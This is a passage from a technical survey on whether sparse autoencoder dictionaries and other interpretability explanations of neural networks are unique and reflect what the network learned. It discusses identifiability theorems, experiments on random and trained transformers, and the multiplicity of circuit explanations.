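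### The gap between possible and actual recovery

Plascencia reported a larger synthetic experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (September 2026). The experiment varied the share of nested features, the sparsity penalty and the SAE's width, and the phase diagram maps which outcome occurred at each combination. The expected outcomes were recovery of the true dictionary and merging of nested features. The data came from 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time when no features were nested.

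Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs on 10 of the 165 combinations, under a protocol fixed in advance. A further 3,300 runs covered all 165 with the faster training method that practitioners use. No run recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged two features by the study's definition. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but in the main 200 runs the typical true feature had a cosine of only 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest learned atom, where chance would give about 0.34. Still, 44 of the 200 runs recovered at least one feature at a cosine of 0.95 or more. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing in the setting tested.

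Of the 3,300 SAEs, only the 200 trained on independent features with enough latents test the uniqueness theorems fairly. A third of the SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to represent 256 atoms. Where features were nested, sparsity alone doesn't determine the child's direction. For the 200 fair runs, Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem guarantees that the exact distribution of activations determines the atoms. The dictionary's spark is 65, so codes with up to 32 active features are also unique. Even so, the best of these settings recovered only 4.6% of the features on average.

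The learned codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In some settings, an average input activated over 100 latents, more than the number of dimensions. The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes allow such solutions because they only exclude other codes that are as sparse as the true one. The results show that this kind of training can reach a dense solution even when a unique sparse one exists. Plascencia tested only ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength. TopK's success in Korznikov and colleagues' simpler test suggests that a strict limit on the number of active latents can avoid the problem.

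### Which premises hold

The table uses $d = 768$, $m = 4096$ and $k = 40$ where a condition depends on size.

| Premise | What the theorems need | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear structure | $x = Az$, exactly or nearly | SAEs miss roughly 15 to 30% of the variance, partly through their own mistakes | Approximately met |
| Small error | At most 0.0066 for activations of length one | Typical SAE errors are around 0.4 | Violated by current SAEs, untestable for the true dictionary |
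| Sparse use | Few features active at once | Some directions are in use on most tokens | Approximately met, violated by dense directions |
| Low coherence | Below $1/79$ | No set of 4,096 directions can go below 0.033 | Violated |
| High spark or restricted isometry | No small set of atoms cancels or nearly cancels | The true atoms are unknown, and a full check is infeasible | Untestable |
| Rich supports | No feature always accompanies another | Labradors never appear without dogs | Violated by nested features, untestable for many others |
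| Enough examples | Many codes for each required support | Most supports never occur, and many features are rare | Violated as stated, though common features have many examples |
| Independence, for ICA and many algorithms | Features occur independently, or nearly so | Related features such as tennis and Wimbledon occur together | Violated |
| Correct size and sparsity | The true $k$, and usually the true $m$ | Nobody knows either for a real network | Untestable |
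| Successful fitting | Training finds the right dictionary | TopK succeeded with equally common features, but most other synthetic tests failed | Violated in most synthetic tests, untestable on real networks |

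## Whether a unique basis would be the network's own

Even if a uniqueness theorem applied to a language model, so that the model's activations determined a single dictionary, that dictionary would depend on both the network and the text it processes. We can separate the two contributions by keeping one fixed and changing the other.

### A dictionary that nobody trained

Suppose a sparse vector $z$ lists 4,096 properties of a text, with at most 40 present at a time. A network multiplies this vector by a matrix $R$ of random Gaussian numbers with 768 rows, so its activation is $x = Rz$. This network has learned nothing. But $R$ has spark 769 with probability 1, so if the properties occur in rich enough combinations and varied strengths, the activations determine both the codes and the dictionary, which is $R$.

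The code here comes from the text, and almost any other random matrix would give the same code. The network supplies the atoms, but they reflect only the random numbers it received.

Changing the text can change whether a feature is identifiable, even when $R$ and the network stay the same, so identifiability is not a property of the network alone. Two properties that always appear together in a fixed proportion can't be told apart, and a property that never appears in the text can't be detected.

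In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) make the same point about linear maps, then test nonlinear layers. They placed three sparse features in two dimensions, which gave a cloud of points with arms along the atoms, and passed the points through a small ReLU network with random weights. The output still had arms, with fewer points between them. In a larger test, they gave random networks either sparse sums or Gaussian noise as input, and SAEs could represent the two sets of outputs almost equally sparsely. Some apparent sparsity may therefore come from the architecture rather than the text or training.

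### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues ran the main experiment in that paper, earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model as released, on the same model before any training, and on versions where they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these randomised versions kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained model a fresh random vector every time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent embedding.

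A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activity. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores evidently depended on consistent words, which the randomised models had but the control lacked, even though its weights were trained.

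The latents did differ between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It stayed low in the randomised models, where latents mostly responded to one or a few words. An SAE on an untrained transformer may therefore be correctly describing a property of the text, namely which words are present.

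Other studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the way word meanings are. They also stress that their result is about the scores and doesn't show that SAEs miss what trained models have learned.

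Agreement between runs may be a better test than readability, since the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 largely disappeared when its weights were random. But agreement doesn't prove learning either, because a good enough method would recover the columns of $R$ every time.

Features that a network seems to have learned to compute can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a linear map can read the AND of every pair of on-off inputs from the activations of suitable random one-layer networks. Finding a feature for "French and mentions a dog" in an activation therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it, or that any later layer uses it.

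### What equal predictions determine

Training pushes a language model towards particular predictions, so we can ask how far those predictions determine the activations. Let $x(s)$ be the activation just before the output for a text $s$, and let $u_y$ be the vector that the model assigns to a possible next token $y$. The model's prediction is

$$p(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(x(s)^\top u_y\big)$$

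Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two models of this form that make identical predictions. The ratio of the probabilities of two tokens must then be the same in both. Taking logarithms gives

$$x'(s)^\top(u'_y-u'_0)=x(s)^\top(u_y-u_0)$$

for every token $y$, where $0$ marks some fixed reference token. If we pick $d$ tokens and put the differences into the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$, this becomes $L'^\top x' = L^\top x$. When both matrices have inverses, $x' = Mx$ for a single invertible matrix $M$ that is the same for every text. The condition on the matrices, called diversity, needs at least $d+1$ tokens. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so it has plenty.

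Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were more linearly similar across models than three earlier layers were. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these models, because they differ in width and don't make identical predictions, but the result is in the expected direction.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the requirements of diversity and equal width, and proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when a linear map relates the parts of their activations that affect the output. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily. If the vectors $u_y$ differ from one another in only two of three dimensions, a second model could put anything in the third, or leave it out. An SAE would still use atoms to represent whatever the third dimension contains.

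Some linear properties then hold either in every model with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, suppose a linear classifier can tell from a text's activation whether the model would answer "yes" if asked whether the text is in English. Under conditions that keep the relevant directions within the part of the activation space that affects the output, a linear classifier can do this for every model with the same predictions.

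These theorems are about the activations just before the output, but researchers mostly fit SAEs to earlier layers. A network could distort the activations in those layers in almost any invertible way, as long as the next layers undo the distortion. The theorems also assume that two models' predictions agree exactly. Marconato and colleagues note that two trained models would agree exactly if both matched the true distribution of text, but a fixed width may prevent them from matching it. The formula also gives every sequence some probability, but some sequences never occur in real text.

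### The code survives, the angles don't

If two models do have linearly related activations, any dictionary for one gives a dictionary for the other:

$$x=Az\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x'=Mx=(MA)z$$

Suppose the first model has atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a map $M$ sends them to the second model's atoms, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. An input with code $(3,2)$ has activation $(3,2)$ in the first model and $(5,2)$ in the second. The code is the same in both, but the angle between the atoms is 90 degrees in the first model and 45 degrees in the second.

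An invertible map therefore preserves some of the conditions for uniqueness but not others. It preserves which sets of atoms are linearly independent, so both models have the same spark. The supports and any statistical independence between features also stay the same. In this example, however, coherence rises from 0 to 0.71, and the restricted isometry constant also changes. A recovery algorithm that needs low coherence could be guaranteed to work for one model but not for another that behaves identically.

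The same goes for SAEs, because an error $x - \hat x$ in the first model becomes $M(x-\hat x)$ in the second. Squared error then weights some errors more and others less than in the first model, so the two models could have different best SAEs at a limited width and sparsity. Comparing their atoms by cosine would also be misleading, and comparing their codes would be better. Steering carries over at the last layer, where adding $Ma_i$ to $x'$ changes the predictions exactly as adding $a_i$ to $x$ does.

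The code is not necessarily what the network has learned, because the random matrix $R$ also preserved it, for the same algebraic reason. A code that recurs in many networks could come from the text they share. However, the difference between single-word latents and more abstract ones suggests that training can change which properties of the text appear in the sum.

### From linear maps to true features

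A linear map between two learned networks doesn't show whether either represents the world correctly. To address this, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, make assumptions about how the data arose. They assume that each class has a vector on the unit sphere, that the true properties of an example form a point scattered around its class vector, and that an unknown function turns each point into a different image. If there are enough classes and their vectors are sufficiently spread out, a network that perfectly minimises cross-entropy loss must represent the true properties up to a linear map.

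Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, build a general argument for sparse features on this theorem:

1. A network trained on structured data represents the hidden properties behind the data linearly.
2. Those properties are sparse, so sparse coding can recover them from the activations.
3. Interpretability scores can check the result, because the true properties are unknown.

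The theorem behind step 1 doesn't yet cover the case in step 2. It assumes as many properties as dimensions, with dense values on a sphere, whereas step 2 is about sparse properties that outnumber the dimensions. For a 768-dimensional activation, the theorem could cover 768 dense properties, but the argument requires something like 4,096 sparse ones. Because of these two mismatches, which Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, superposition is still an assumption here and has not been shown to follow from training.

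They do offer some direct evidence for it. In a vision model, adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gives roughly the activations for a picture of both. Across ten further examples, such sums matched significantly better than a baseline, but sums of the raw pixels did not.

However, a sum of atoms for simple properties can't show which properties belong to the same object. "A blue triangle and a red square" and "a blue square and a red triangle" contain the same four properties, so their activations would be identical if each were just the sum of its properties' atoms. A network that tells the two apart needs something more, such as an atom for "blue triangle". The sparse code that fits its activations would then differ from the obvious list of properties in the world. Klindt and colleagues list this as an open problem.

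Step 2 also requires all the conditions of the uniqueness theorems to hold. Klindt and colleagues suggest that SAEs may disagree because they are poor at sparse coding. That explanation holds on synthetic data, but Nelson and colleagues' stronger encoders didn't make runs agree more on Pythia-160M.

Step 3 assumes that a true property is always easier to interpret than a mixture, and "French text that mentions a dog" is a counterexample. The results on untrained transformers also count against this step, as do the high scores that Korznikov and colleagues got from nearly random atoms.

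### When predictions are only nearly equal

Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence even when no linear map relates their activations.

In their construction, each label has a direction, and the activations for that label cluster around it. The second model rearranges the directions, moving each cluster along with its label, so neighbouring labels end up far apart. If the label vectors are long, both models put nearly all the probability on the same label and differ only in the tiny probabilities they give the other labels. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence between the two models' probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between their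 activations after the best linear alignment never rose above about 0.001.

The exact theorem fails here because it relies on every probability ratio, including ratios between two extremely unlikely tokens, which training hardly constrains. Nielsen and colleagues point out that in language, too, often only a few next tokens are plausible.

They saw similar rearrangements in image classifiers with two-dimensional activations. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two classifiers had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1. This pair therefore shows that classifiers can perform equally well and still arrange their clusters differently, but it doesn't show whether this can happen when their predictions are nearly equal.

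Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance $\varepsilon$, which takes unlikely labels into account, and prove that the dissimilarity between activations is at most $2d\varepsilon$. Since the dissimilarity is normally between 0 and 1, the bound is informative for $d = 768$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00065. The distance between the image classifiers was about 1.55, and the bound would have been informative only below 0.25. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar activations, which is some reason to hope that large models do better than the worst case.

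In superposition, a linear relation between two networks' dictionaries is sufficient for the networks to share a code, but not necessary. Suppose every activation in Nielsen and colleagues' construction lay exactly along its label's direction. Each input would then use one atom, and rearranging the directions would leave every code unchanged, even if no linear map could produce the new arrangement.

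### Using the network's computation

If we want features that belong to the network, it makes sense to use more than a sample of its activations. Suppose two features mix freely and fill a plane, so sparsity can't pick out any directions in it. If the next layer applies ReLU to the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, the network itself treats those two axes differently from all others, and we could discover this by changing $x$ and observing the output.

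Shi and colleagues describe a theorem of this kind by Liu (2026), for functions of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_i \sigma_i(v_i^\top x)$$

Someone who can choose any $x$ and observe a noisy value of $F(x)$ can recover the directions $v_i$, even if there are more of them than dimensions and the functions $\sigma_i$ all differ. With ReLUs, this is possible because $F$ has a crease wherever $v_i^\top x = 0$, and the change in gradient across the crease points along $v_i$. The features don't have to be sparse, and the recovered directions don't depend on any text.

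The theorem has conditions that rule out degenerate cases, and quadratic functions show why some are necessary. Since

$$x_1^2+x_2^2=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$$

no number of queries could tell us whether the directions were the axes or the diagonals.

In an ordinary layer of neurons, the $v_i$ are the neurons' input weights, which anyone with the model can inspect without queries. They are the network's own, but they can be hard to interpret because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to dictionaries. The $v_i$ are also directions the network reads from, and these generally aren't the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary.

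End-to-end SAEs are trained by inserting the reconstruction $\hat x$ into the model and penalising changes in the model's predictions, instead of (or as well as) the distance between $\hat x$ and $x$. This helps to leave out parts of the activation that later layers don't use. It also removes one kind of arbitrariness, because a linear change of coordinates that later layers undo doesn't change the predictions.

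But it doesn't resolve the basic ambiguity. The dictionaries $A$ and $AM$ give the same reconstruction and therefore the same predictions, so only sparsity can distinguish them. It also introduces another ambiguity, because we can add to any atom a direction that has no effect on later layers without changing the loss.

Another approach is to split the trained weights themselves into simple parts. Without further requirements, this has the same problem. For any two perpendicular unit vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the plane,

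$$a_1a_1^\top+a_2a_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so a layer that copies its input splits into two parts in infinitely many ways. We could ask for parts of which only a few matter on each input, but whether a split meets that requirement depends on the inputs, so the data come back in.

### Many explanations of one network

Interventions can rule out explanations that merely fit the activations, but they may still leave a great many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for certain kinds of explanation.

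They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

Next they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested each possible location by changing a step of the algorithm and the matching neurons together, then checking that the outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

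When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These networks do very little, so many different explanations can fit them. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, and then levelled off. A language model has to do vastly more, but nobody has shown that this narrows the explanations to one.

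The contrast with Liu's theorem comes mostly from what counts as an explanation. Liu fixes the form of the function and allows any query, whereas Méloux and colleagues accept any assignment of neuron activity to true and false that passes the test, so many assignments qualify. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different circuit. They favour a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. They also consider giving up on uniqueness, because an explanation that lets people predict and control a model's behaviour can be useful even if others work equally well.
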